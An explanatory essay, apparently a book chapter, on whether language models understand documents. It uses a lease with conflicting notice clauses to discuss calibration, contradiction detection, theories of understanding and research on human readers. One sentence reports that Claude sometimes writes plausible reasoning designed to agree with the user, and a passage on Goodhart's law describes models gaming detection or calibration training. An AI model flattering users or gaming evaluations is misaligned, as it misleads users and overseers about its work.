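# Do Language Models Understand What They Read? Confidence and Contradiction as Signs of Comprehension

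## How a language model reads a document, and how its signals are scored

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next text in a sequence, and usually trained further to follow instructions. People give these models contracts, medical notes and research papers and ask for a summary, an answer or a list of the main claims. The output is nearly always fluent, so fluency is a poor guide to whether the model interpreted the document correctly. Two other signs of comprehension that researchers have proposed are how confident the model is in its interpretation of a text and whether it detects contradictions within the text.

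Suppose a twenty-page lease on a flat gives two different notice periods. Clause 4 lets the tenant leave on thirty days' written notice, but clause 19, many pages later under a heading about the return of keys, requires sixty days. The tenant asks a model for a summary, and it writes a page covering rent, deposit, repairs and pets, which also says the tenant may leave on thirty days' notice. The lease supports every line of the summary, but a tenant who relies on it may still owe an extra month's rent.

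The model has processed the lease and produced a usable summary. Understanding, in the ordinary sense, also requires grasping how the parts of a text relate to one another. A careful reader who reached clause 19 would turn back to clause 4, because the two conflict. Philosophers dispute what this grasp consists of and whether a language model can have it, but on any account, a reader who missed the conflict has missed something about the lease.

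Well-supported summaries can be lopsided in practice too. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models sets of conflicting passages to summarize. They scored each summary on the share of its claims that the passages support and, separately, on how evenly it draws on the passages. On passages with opposing viewpoints, OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 92.5% for support and 34.5 for unevenness, where 0 means equal use of every passage and 100 means total reliance on one. The bias was towards the passage that came first. When the passages described different things that share a name, the first passage accounted for 69% of the measured contribution with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Such a preference would produce the lease summary above.

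### From text to tokens to answer

Before a model processes the lease, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. *Tokens*, a tutorial from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, splits the sentence "The tokenizer rocks." into five tokens, with "tokenizer" broken in two and the full stop counted separately. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives a token's length as about 3.5 English characters, so a lease of 50,000 characters is about 14,000 tokens.

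All of these have to fit in the context window, the text a model can refer to while it writes, including its own output. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to a working memory, separate from the much larger body of text used in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, and Claude Fable 5 has one of a million. The lease fills less than 2% of either, so a small window is no longer a likely explanation when a model overlooks something on page seventeen, as it once was. However, a model may not use everything that fits. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, a decline that engineers call context rot.

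The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which dozens of successive layers then revise. These vectors are the model's internal states. In an example from Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), the word "bank" starts with the same vector in a sentence about a river and a sentence about depositing money, but the layers revise it into two very different vectors.

A token's vector takes in context through attention, an operation that draws information from other positions. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe what amounts to a lookup. Each token produces a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which carries the content. A later token produces a query. The network compares the query with all the stored keys and mixes in the corresponding values in proportion to how well each key matches. Many such lookups run in parallel. In Llama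 3 70B, which is far smaller than the leading models, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions). At the end of the lease, the same calculation gives nearly nine million links.

In the models behind today's chatbots, these links run in one direction, so a token can draw only on the text before it. The vectors for clause 4 therefore contain nothing about clause 19 and don't change when the model reads clause 19. If the model registers the contradiction at all, it does so at clause 19 or later, when a query there retrieves clause 4, or while it is writing the answer. A question placed before the lease can also affect how the network processes both clauses, whereas a question placed after it can affect only what the network retrieves from them.

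The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. After "The tenant may leave on", the model might give 0.80 to "thirty" and 0.15 to "sixty". Most systems sample from these probabilities instead of always taking the most likely token, so the same question about the same lease can produce "thirty" on one run and "sixty" on the next. Writing one token at a time does not rule out planning. Anthropic's researchers reported in March 2025 that Claude, when writing verse, picks possible rhyme words before writing the line that leads to them.

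Newer models also write a reasoning trace, which is working that comes before the answer. The trace is more tokens in the same window, but the answer can draw on it, and a model can use it to compare the two notice clauses before committing to either. The difference can be large. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes a test in which models received sets of spatial relations that could not all hold and were told to infer a relation between two objects or point out the inconsistency. GPT-4o, which writes no trace, recognised the contradiction in 15% of 380 cases, while the reasoning model o4-mini did so in 98.95%. A fairer comparison is probably between DeepSeek-V3 (38%) and DeepSeek-R1 (58%), a reasoning model built on the same base. The relations were artificial, and the instructions told the models that an inconsistency was possible, which a tenant asking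 for a summary does not do. A trace is also weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. In the same work, Anthropic found that Claude sometimes writes a plausible-sounding argument designed to agree with the user.

### Two signals and three kinds of conflict

A confidence signal is any number or phrase that people use to judge how likely a model's reading is to be right. It can come from the token probabilities, from asking the model how sure it is, or from the share of repeated answers that agree. It is meant to show people which parts of the reading to check. In the lease example, clause 19 would ideally lower the probability that the model assigns to "thirty".

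That hope can fail because a confidence score may refer to something narrower than the claim a reader cares about. Clause 4 is clear, so a model that retrieved only clause 4 has good grounds for high confidence in it. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, insists on measuring confidence at the unit where people will use it, because high confidence in a token does not make it likely that the system has the debit or credit relation right. Similarly, a score for the word "thirty" does not measure confidence in the claim that the tenant owes thirty days' notice.

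A contradiction signal is a model's report, or an internal sign, that two statements cannot both be true or cannot both be obeyed. It is meant to show whether the model has combined information from separate parts of the text, which copying single sentences accurately does not require. Many mismatches are not contradictions. A lease can require thirty days' notice from the tenant and sixty from the landlord, and a dated amendment may replace clause 4. Yang and colleagues distinguish explicit conflicts, which can be found by comparing passages directly, from implicit ones, which take at least two steps of inference. The conflict in the lease is explicit. It would be implicit if clause 19 instead required the tenant to attend an inspection before leaving and scheduled that inspection at least forty-five days after notice.

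The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (2024) sorts conflicts by where the two sides come from, and later papers have largely kept its scheme.

*Within the text.* The survey uses "inter-context conflict" for any contradiction among the materials in the model's context window, such as two web pages fetched by a search tool. The contradiction between clause 4 and clause 19 is an example within a single document. This kind of conflict bears most directly on comprehension of a document, yet Yang and colleagues note that most earlier work studied conflicts between a text and a model's prior knowledge.

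A document can conflict with what the model learned in training. Suppose thirty days is the usual period in the leases a model trained on, but the lease it is reading requires ninety. Reading well then means using the ninety days stated in the lease. Noticing the mismatch can still be valuable, because a lease may depart from the usual period by mistake or in breach of the law. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) identifies updated information as a prevalent cause of such conflicts, which arise when the world changes after training and the document reflects the change.

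A model's own answers can contradict each other. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes inconsistencies in learned knowledge that lead a model to answer differently when a question is rephrased, and *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes them mainly to conflicting training data. A document in the context window can also cause inconsistent answers. The model may answer from clause 4 of the lease when the question mentions moving out and from clause 19 when it mentions keys. Its answers then disagree because the clauses conflict, so low agreement between repeated answers, which is a confidence signal, reflects the same conflict that a contradiction signal measures.

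An inconsistency in a model's output does not show whether the error came from the document or the model. Lonkar points out that when an arithmetic check fails on facts extracted from an invoice, the invoice itself may be inconsistent or the system may have introduced the error. Likewise, if a model's list of claims from a lease contains both thirty and sixty days, someone has to check the lease to find out whether the landlord drafted it badly or the model misread it.

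### Scoring the signals

Suppose the model extracts ten claims from the lease and gives each a confidence, and a lawyer then marks each claim correct or incorrect. Six of the eight claims with confidence 0.9 are correct, and so is one of the two with confidence 0.6.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the claims with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the claims into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its group's share of the claims. Accuracy is 0.75 in the 0.9 group and 0.5 in the 0.6 group, so

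ECE = 0.8 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.2 × |0.50 − 0.60| = 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14.

The model is overconfident by 14 percentage points on average. ECE depends on how the claims are grouped, a weakness that Lonkar also notes. If both of the 0.6 claims had been correct, the ECE would be 0.20 with two groups but only 0.04 with all ten claims pooled, because overconfidence in one group would offset underconfidence in the other.

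Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The common measure is AUC, also written AUROC, which *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Seven correct claims and three incorrect ones make 21 pairs. In six pairs, the correct claim has 0.9 and the incorrect one 0.6, and each pair counts as 1. The two scores are equal in thirteen pairs, which count as a half each. The incorrect claim has the higher score in the remaining two, which count as 0. The AUC is therefore (6 + 6.5)/21, or about 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

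The two measures can come apart completely, as other ways of scoring the same ten claims show:

| Confidence given to the ten claims | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for eight, 0.6 for two (the original) | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 for the same eight, 0.5 for the same two | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 for all ten | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 for the seven correct, 0.2 for the three incorrect | 0.55 | 1.00 |

Lowering the numbers in the second row makes calibration perfect but doesn't help the lawyer, who still has two errors hidden among eight claims that all look alike. The third row is even worse for her. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same kind of example, a system that is right 60% of the time and always gives a score of 0.6, and *CALIBER* (2026) warns about ECE for the same reason. The scores in the last row make no sense as probabilities,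 but they would lead her straight to the three errors. Real models can show a similar pattern. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) shows GPT-3.5 reaching a respectable AUC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions while remaining overconfident.

When confidence only weakly separates right answers from wrong ones, a user who filters out errors also discards many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5%, a user would have to discard 52% of the correct answers. The loss is still about 28% at an AUC of 0.85, and it falls below 5% only at 0.95 or more. They studied factual recall without a document, and found that reported AUCs cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. Reading a supplied text may be easier or harder, but filtering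 by confidence involves the same tradeoff between removing errors and keeping correct answers.

A cut-off turns the signal into flags, and precision and recall measure how accurate and complete those flags are. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the flags catch. If the lawyer checks every claim with confidence below 0.7, she checks two and finds one error, so precision is 1/2. There are three errors in total, so recall is 1/3. Checking all ten claims would raise recall to 1 and lower precision to 3/10.

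Scoring a contradiction signal requires both precision and recall, because a model that flags everything has perfect recall. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) planted flaws in contracts and tested whether models could detect them. On one set of contracts with planted inconsistencies between sections, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of 90%, but its precision was 48% and its accuracy 47%. These figures imply that about half the contracts contained a flaw and that the model also flagged roughly 95% of the clean ones. Flagging every contract would have given higher precision and recall.

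A detector's precision is lower on real documents because few pairs of statements conflict. A lease with 100 clauses has 4,950 pairs. If one pair conflicts, a detector that catches it and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag about 50 pairs in total, so its precision is about 2%.

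## Theories of what separates understanding from processing

A detector that caught every conflict in a lease, with few false alarms, would be useful however it worked internally. Whether its success would also show that the model understands the lease depends on what understanding is. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about that, and the same facts can count as understanding under one account but not under another.

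### Understanding as a relation between a system and a target

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) set out the main options without choosing among them. They treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, so "Does the model understand the lease?" is incomplete until both are specified. The system could be a type of neural network, one trained model, a trained model with a search tool, or a model and its user. If the tenant asks whether the clause about keys matters and the model then finds the sixty days, the tenant and model together have understood something the model alone had missed. The target could be the wording of clause 4, the tenant's obligations under the whole lease, or tenancy law, and a model might understand the wording but still be wrong about the obligations.

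Accounts of the relation itself fall into two families. On model-based accounts, understanding a target consists in having representations, algorithms or other internal properties that capture its structure. On ability-based accounts, it consists in being able to do things like answer questions, make predictions or work out what would follow if something were different. Either kind of account can also require that the system acquired its model or ability through the right sort of causal connection with the target. Another possible requirement is experience. Perhaps nobody fully understands grief, for example, without having felt it.

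Chen and colleagues try these ideas on two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of observed distances for particular times and returns the matching entry. It gets 83% of the items on a test right. EQUATION computes

d = ½ × g × t²,

where d is distance, g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is time. That gives 4.9 metres after one second and 19.6 metres after two. The formula ignores air resistance, however, and EQUATION gets only 76% right.

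| Account or requirement | Program favoured | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | EQUATION | It represents how distance depends on time |
| Ability-based, going by the test alone | LOOK-UP | It has the higher score |
| Ability-based, going by new times as well | EQUATION | LOOK-UP has no entry to return |
| Causal history, as an extra requirement | Either | It depends on where the table and the formula came from |
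| Experience, as an extra requirement | Neither | Nothing in the example bears on it |

The ability-based verdict flips because it depends on how wide a range of performance is counted. If the test had 100 items, all with times in the table, adding 100 times missing from the table would cut LOOK-UP's score to 41.5%. EQUATION would stay near 76% if the formula is about as accurate on the new times. Few people who use a benchmark care only about the items in it, so the broader test seems fairer. But someone then has to decide how broad it should be, and no finite set of results can determine that.

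Causal history is less decisive than it first looks. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, the program has a direct link to falling objects, including the effects of air resistance. Chen and colleagues think this could support a narrow claim of understanding, though hardly an understanding of gravity. They don't specify a history for EQUATION, but its accuracy suggests that real measurements shaped it too.

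Model-based accounts have their own difficulty, because an internal representation may have no effect on what a system does. A person whose brain somehow encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it doesn't seem to understand the law.

Much of the disagreement over the two programs comes from confusing what understanding is with what counts as evidence of it. On an ability-based account, performing well over the right range is understanding, while on a model-based account it is only evidence about the inside of the system. Inferring understanding from performance can be sound for one kind of system and unsound for another. A high score on the bar exam is decent evidence that a law graduate understands law, because in people the score tends to go with other knowledge and abilities. GPT-4 scored in the top 10%, but Chen and colleagues point out that the score may not reflect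 the same general ability in a model.

### Right answers without understanding

Much of the appeal of model-based accounts comes from imaginary machines that answer perfectly but seem to understand nothing. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) introduced the best known of these, the Chinese Room, to challenge claims about software from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and leaves angrily without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, though the story never says so, because the program had a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

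Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching symbols by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, the rules a program, and the symbols he sends back answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he has no idea that the story is about a hamburger. He has everything that a computer running the program would have, so running the program can't be enough for understanding. In his words, the symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics", which means that there are rules for arranging them but they have no meaning. Searle still accepts that machines can think, because he considers brains to be machines, and he holds that an artificial device with the same causal powers as a brain could also understand.

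The usual objection to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rule book and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle replies that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender of the objection can answer that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle responds that the Chinese subsystem knows only that one squiggle follows another, and that crediting it with more assumes what the defender is trying to prove.

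That charge seems to apply to both sides. The man's ignorance shows only what he himself understands, and the dispute is about whether a process he carries out could understand something he doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes a related reply, that running a program can create understanding without creating consciousness. Someone who holds this view won't be persuaded by the fact that nobody in the room has any sense of following the story.

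Another objection, the robot reply, is that the program would understand if it were connected to a camera and mechanical limbs. Searle observes that this concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough, and adds that the camera's signals would reach the man as more symbols. His answer is good if understanding requires the man to know what the symbols stand for, but weaker if, as some philosophers of language believe, a causal connection with the world can matter without anyone being aware of it.

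He has a stronger reply to the objection that we credit other people with understanding purely on their behaviour, and so should credit a computer that behaves equally well. He answers that he is asking what he attributes to others when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. In the terms used above, behaviour is evidence of understanding, while his question is about what constitutes it.

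Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, reached a narrower conclusion with a simpler machine. He imagines programmers making an enormous but finite list of every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which one party's remarks are all sensible. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that start with it, picks one and prints the next line. After the person replies, it searches for conversations that start with all three sentences, and so on. The machine could pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by typed conversation. Yet it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever remark in advance. Block compares it to a man who appears to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but only relays each one's moves to the other.

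Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. He was writing about intelligence, in the sense of thought or reason, but the point also applies to understanding. Unlike Searle, Block does not object to programs as such. He thinks a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could have intelligence of its own, even though people designed it.

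An obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. Block roughly estimates that there are about 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine need only be logically possible, since his target is a definition of intelligence. One could repair the definition by requiring sensible replies without such explosive growth in the resources needed, but that puts a condition on the internal processing, which is what he was arguing for. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its internal processes. If that is right, the example does not refute an ability-based account.

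The numbers matter more for real systems than for definitions. A model that answers questions about a lease drafted this morning can't be retrieving a stored answer about that lease. It could still be matching the lease to thousands of similar ones and giving their usual answer, such as thirty days, which is closer to LOOK-UP than to EQUATION. Where a given model falls between the two is partly an empirical question. The evidence Chen and colleagues cite from inside models is mixed. A network trained on moves in the board game Othello represented the state of the board, but the map implied by a network trained on taxi routes contained impossible streets.

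### Can text alone supply meaning?

People wrote the rules for the Chinese Room and the lines for Block's machine. A language model acquires whatever rules it has by training on text, and Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that this training cannot teach it meaning. By form they mean any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation

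M ⊆ E × I,

a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use it to evoke. To understand is to recover i from e. "Open the window!" goes with a wish about an actual window. Expressions also have a conventional meaning that stays the same from one use to the next, but this too must connect them to something outside language. A pile of text contains only the e's. However large the pile, a learner that sees nothing else has no way to find out what the e's go with.

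In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and one day cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult, the octopus can send the sort of praise B used to send, and A supplies the meaning. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no useful answer, because it has never connected the words for sticks or bears with anything. Similarly, a model trained only on Java source code, without ever seeing a program's output, would have no basis for executing a program.

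In December 2019 Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear emergency as a prompt, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots handle such requests far better. This counts against the prediction that a system trained on form will fail a sensitive enough test, but it does not fully refute the argument, which covers only systems trained purely to predict text. Bender and Koller accept that some of what is missing could come from other data, such as pairs of sentences labelled with how they relate, code with tests of its inputs and outputs, and text joined to images. Most models that people now use to read documents have been further trained to follow instructions, often with human feedback, which Chen and colleagues count as a causal link between the model and the world. The strict argument therefore no longer applies to these models, but a looser version does, because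 most of their training data was still text and it is unclear how much the rest added.

Another reply is that text is never bare form. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a logic student, sends a text message with the same words. Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved the theorem, while the ants have said nothing. Luke has had no contact with Peano, and all he knows of him comes from one mistaken sentence whose description fits Gödel, so neither contact nor his beliefs secure the reference. His word refers to Peano because he picked it up from people whose use of it traces back to Peano.

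This view is called externalism, and a well-known argument for it comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. He imagined a Twin Earth where the stuff in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. "Water" there refers to that stuff, even when the speakers know no chemistry, because their word has always been connected with it. The words in a language model's training text also have a history of connection with things in the world, so the model's words may refer to coconuts, or to Peano, even though the model has had no direct contact with either.

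Mandelkern and Linzen say only that models' words may refer to things. Reference could require belonging to a community of speakers, which could require at least an implicit intention to use words as the community does. They leave open whether models have such intentions, but warn against holding models to a higher standard than children, who refer to things without any theory of what they are doing. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, think that generated words can inherit reference through a causal chain back to human originals, even if no human supervises the process. A program that draws single words at random could print a "Shakespeare" that refers to Shakespeare, but a whole sentence produced that way would lack the right connection to any original in which someone had put those words together.

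These replies weaken the claim that a model's words are about nothing, but they do much less to show comprehension, because externalism makes reference easy. Luke refers to Peano while being wrong about him. A summary that gives the tenant thirty days can refer to the tenant, the flat and that period, and still misreport the lease. Mandelkern and Linzen note the difference themselves. They ask whether a model's words relate to the world at all, while Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn how words relate to the world.

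### Shallow and deep understanding of language

Human reading suggests that understanding comes in degrees, whereas the arguments so far mostly treat it as present or absent. *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2026), an opinion piece first posted in 2025, separates shallow from deep understanding. A shallow reader recognizes the words, works out how they fit together and forms an abstract representation of what the sentence means, using only knowledge of how people use language. A deep reader also builds a situation model, a representation of who is involved, where they are, what they want and what causes what. That model draws on memories, knowledge of the world and sometimes perception.

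They hypothesize that the brain's core language system, a network of frontal and temporal areas, achieves only shallow understanding. For deeper understanding, they propose, it must pass information to other brain systems, a step they call exportation. They cite evidence that the language areas respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about walking a dog, which suggests that these areas don't check whether a sentence is plausible. Severe damage to the language areas can also leave a person's conceptual knowledge intact.

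The best evidence that the language system exports information to other brain regions comes from reading about other people's minds. A region near the junction of the right temporal and parietal lobes responds when people read about what a character believes, even if no question follows. It doesn't respond the same way to logically similar passages about physical representations. The evidence is weaker for physical reasoning, navigation and visual imagery, and some studies have found no exportation. Activity in the expected region also wouldn't prove that a reader had understood, since people can try to picture a situation and fail. Researchers don't know whether the language system sends each message to a suitable region or broadcasts everything widely.

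According to Casto and colleagues, the language system handles only short stretches of text, and anything much longer than a sentence has to go to systems that can hold more context. Clauses 4 and 19 of the lease are each short enough for the language system, but they are too far apart for it to detect the conflict between them. On this hypothesis, a person could understand both clauses at the shallow level and miss the conflict. The implicit version of the conflict, with the inspection, demands even more, because the reader has to place the notice, the inspection and the move on one timeline. Casto and colleagues also expect the depth of processing to depend on the reader's purpose. They expect people to process a doctor's account of a treatment more deeply after being diagnosed with the condition, and a tenant about to move out probably reads clause 19 with similar care.

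Casto and colleagues name GPT-2 as one of the clearest examples of a system with only shallow understanding. Later models are harder to place. Some have developed internal specializations for language and for other kinds of cognition without being designed to, and whether deep understanding in a machine needs separate modules is still an open question. Casto and colleagues also concede that researchers have no agreed way to measure depth of understanding from behaviour, which is most of what a model's users can see.

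### What the two signals could show on each account

On an ability-based account, detecting contradictions comes close to being part of understanding. A model that reliably detects conflicts between clauses, however they are worded and however far apart they are, and doesn't flag conflicts that are only apparent, has one of the abilities that understanding a lease consists of. Confidence concerns how far the model's reading can be trusted, which in Chen and colleagues' terms is a different target from the lease. A good lawyer may interpret a lease correctly and still doubt her reading, and a model can be perfectly calibrated but unable to identify which of its claims are wrong.

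On a model-based account, both signals are only evidence of understanding. A model that flags clause 19 may have represented two notice periods that apply to the same person and compared them. But a crude program that flags any two different numbers near the word "notice" would produce the same result. One way to tell them apart is to edit clause 19 so that the sixty days bind the landlord. The crude program will still flag the clause, but a system that represents who owes what to whom should not. Low confidence in "thirty" is harder to interpret. The conflict could have caused it, but so could an unusual phrase, or probability being split between "thirty" and alternatives such as "30" and "one month". Inspecting the model's internal states is more direct, but the methods can be unreliable, and what they find may play no part in producing the answer.

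On either account, a model's failure to mention a contradiction is weak evidence that it didn't understand the text, because its output may not show everything it understood. A model asked only for a summary might notice the contradiction and leave it out. The omission is much stronger evidence if the model was told to look for contradictions.

Neither signal is strong evidence about causal history, since two systems with very different pasts could print the same warning. They are even weaker evidence of experience. A system could say "I'm not sure" without feeling unsure, since a model can learn the phrase from text and Block's programmers could have written it into their conversations. Even in people, the feeling of having understood is an unreliable guide to whether they have. Searle could follow his rule book and send out the Chinese for "clause 19 contradicts clause 4" or "seventy per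 cent certain" without knowing what he had said, so even perfect precision and recall would not weaken his argument.

Even if performance counts as evidence of understanding, training can make that evidence unreliable. Chen and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If developers train a model on leases with planted contradictions, it may learn to recognize planted sentences, perhaps by an abrupt change of style, and score well without comparing any clauses. If they reward it only for calibration, it can learn to report its average accuracy as its confidence in every claim. Bender and Koller describe a similar problem with a test of argument comprehension. BERT, a language model from 2018, did surprisingly well on the test, but its performance fell to chance when researchers added altered items that negated one part of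 the original.

Success at a task can still be evidence of understanding when a model has been trained for it. Law students practise spotting inconsistent clauses, and they get better at reading contracts as a result. But LOOK-UP does well on every time in its table, so the evidence has to come from conflicts unlike the ones in the training data, such as conflicts in other kinds of document or ones that take several steps to infer.

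## What studies of human readers show about confidence and contradiction

Psychologists tested confidence and contradiction as signs of comprehension in people decades before anyone tested them in language models. They faced a similar problem, since a student can repeat a passage, and even answer questions about it, without connecting its parts.

The psychologist Walter Kintsch distinguished three things a reader can take from a text. The most superficial is the wording, such as the phrase "thirty days' written notice" in a lease. The second is the statements the text makes, whatever words it uses, such as that the tenant must give written notice thirty days before she leaves. The third is the situation model, which Casto and colleagues require for deep understanding. The tenant has one if she can work out that to leave on 1 July she must send her letter by 1 June. She could remember the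 statements in clauses 4 and 19 without noticing that they conflict. The conflict is much harder to miss once she tries to pick a date for the letter, because the two clauses give dates a month apart.

Kintsch's construction-integration model describes how readers build these representations. As Richter and Singer (2017) explain it, each new piece of text first activates many ideas, including some irrelevant to the message. Activation then accumulates in the ideas with the most links to one another, the others drop out, and the reader carries a few of the most active ones forward to the next piece. Researchers increasingly add a stage called validation, in which the reader continuously checks whether the developing message is accurate and consistent. If clause 4 is no longer active by page seventeen, and nothing in clause 19 brings it back, the reader cannot check clause 19 against it.

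### Why readers miss contradictions

In the error-detection method, researchers put a contradiction into a text and see whether readers report it. Markman (1979), in *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, used it with elementary school children. Some contradictions were explicit and others required an inference. Even twelve-year-olds missed obvious ones, although they could recall the relevant information. In later experiments, Markman had children repeat the two conflicting sentences, so that both would be in working memory at once, and warned children that there was a problem to find. She concluded that to notice an inconsistency, readers must store both statements, draw any necessary inference, bring the results back into working memory and compare them. Third to sixth graders could do this but did not do it spontaneously.

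A reader can miss a contradiction between two statements because she never stored both, or because she stored both but never compared them. *What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text?* calls these representation and comparison difficulties, and there is evidence for each. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, Otero and Kintsch (1992) had people read brief paragraphs that contained contradictory statements. Many didn't notice the contradictions, and on a later memory test these readers often recalled only one of the two statements, or neither. They seem to have had representation difficulties, though they may also have forgotten a statement between reading and recall.

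*Text validation* found the other kind of failure in people who judged whether sentences were consistent with what they had just read. They missed almost half of the inconsistencies. When the researchers turned the same sentences into direct questions, people answered about as accurately for the inconsistent ones as for the consistent ones, so they knew the facts that should have revealed the conflict. Such conflicts can slow reading, and the proposed explanation is that a passive check detects them without reliably making the reader aware of them. If so, readers' reports of a contradiction and its effects on their reading are separate signals, and the effects can occur without a report.

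Some of Otero and Kintsch's readers recalled both statements but explained the contradiction away. A tenant might decide that the sixty days apply only to people who have lost their keys, although the lease doesn't say so. She has done more to interpret clause 19 than someone who has forgotten clause 4, but both would tell a researcher that the lease is consistent. Otero and Kintsch simulated these failures with the construction-integration model by exaggerating the extra weight that readers normally give to important statements. On this account, people who miss a contradiction believe too strongly in their overall interpretation of the text, or in what they thought beforehand. The simulation shows that such a bias would be enough to produce the failures, but not that it caused them in these readers.

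### The illusion of knowing

In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) measured both how confident readers were and whether they noticed contradictions. They asked 94 psychology students to each read three short texts and look for contradictions. In two of the texts, the last sentence contradicted the one just before it. One text about politics described frequent changes in which candidates people preferred, then explained "this stability in the opinions of the electorate". After each text, students rated their understanding from 1 to 4. Glenberg and colleagues counted an illusion of knowing whenever a student missed the contradiction but gave a rating of 3 or 4.

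Half the students read the contradictory paragraph alone, and the other half read it after two introductory paragraphs. The last sentence also had two versions. One used the phrase "this stability", which refers back to something the reader should already know about, so she looks for it and finds fluctuations instead. The other ended with "thus stabilizing political opinions", which presents the stability as new information that she can simply add to what she has already read.

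| Text | Missed the contradiction | Missed it and rated understanding 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph, wording refers back | 11% | 6% |
| One paragraph, wording presents it as new | 32% | 15% |
| Three paragraphs, wording refers back | 36% | 23% |
| Three paragraphs, wording presents it as new | 62% | 51% |

Students with the longer texts wrongly reported a contradiction in the last two sentences of 19% of the intact texts, compared with 15% for the short ones, so they had not simply become more reluctant to report problems.

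The ratings were almost useless for telling who had found the contradiction. Across all four conditions, students gave a 3 or 4 in 80% of the cases where they had found it and in 68% of the cases where they had missed it. Treated as a confidence signal, the ratings have an AUC of about 0.56. The comparison is a little unfair to the students, because finding a contradiction is a good reason to say that the text makes less sense, so a low rating doesn't necessarily mean that the reader failed to understand it.

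Glenberg and colleagues suggest that students who had missed the contradiction were so confident because readers don't actively monitor their comprehension. They assume that they understand until something produces an error signal, such as an unfamiliar technical term or a phrase like "this stability" that matches nothing earlier. This takes almost no effort and usually works on familiar subjects. But a student who never compares the two contradictory sentences gets no error signal, so she stays confident. In an earlier study by the same group, a passage contradicted something that readers had to infer from a 1,600-word text, and nobody told them to look for a contradiction. Of those readers, 95% were confident that they understood the contradictory passage.

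### How well people judge their own comprehension

Most research on this question uses texts without planted errors. Participants read several texts, predict how well they will do on a test of each, and then take the tests. Researchers correlate each person's predictions with that person's scores. The correlation measures discrimination, not calibration.

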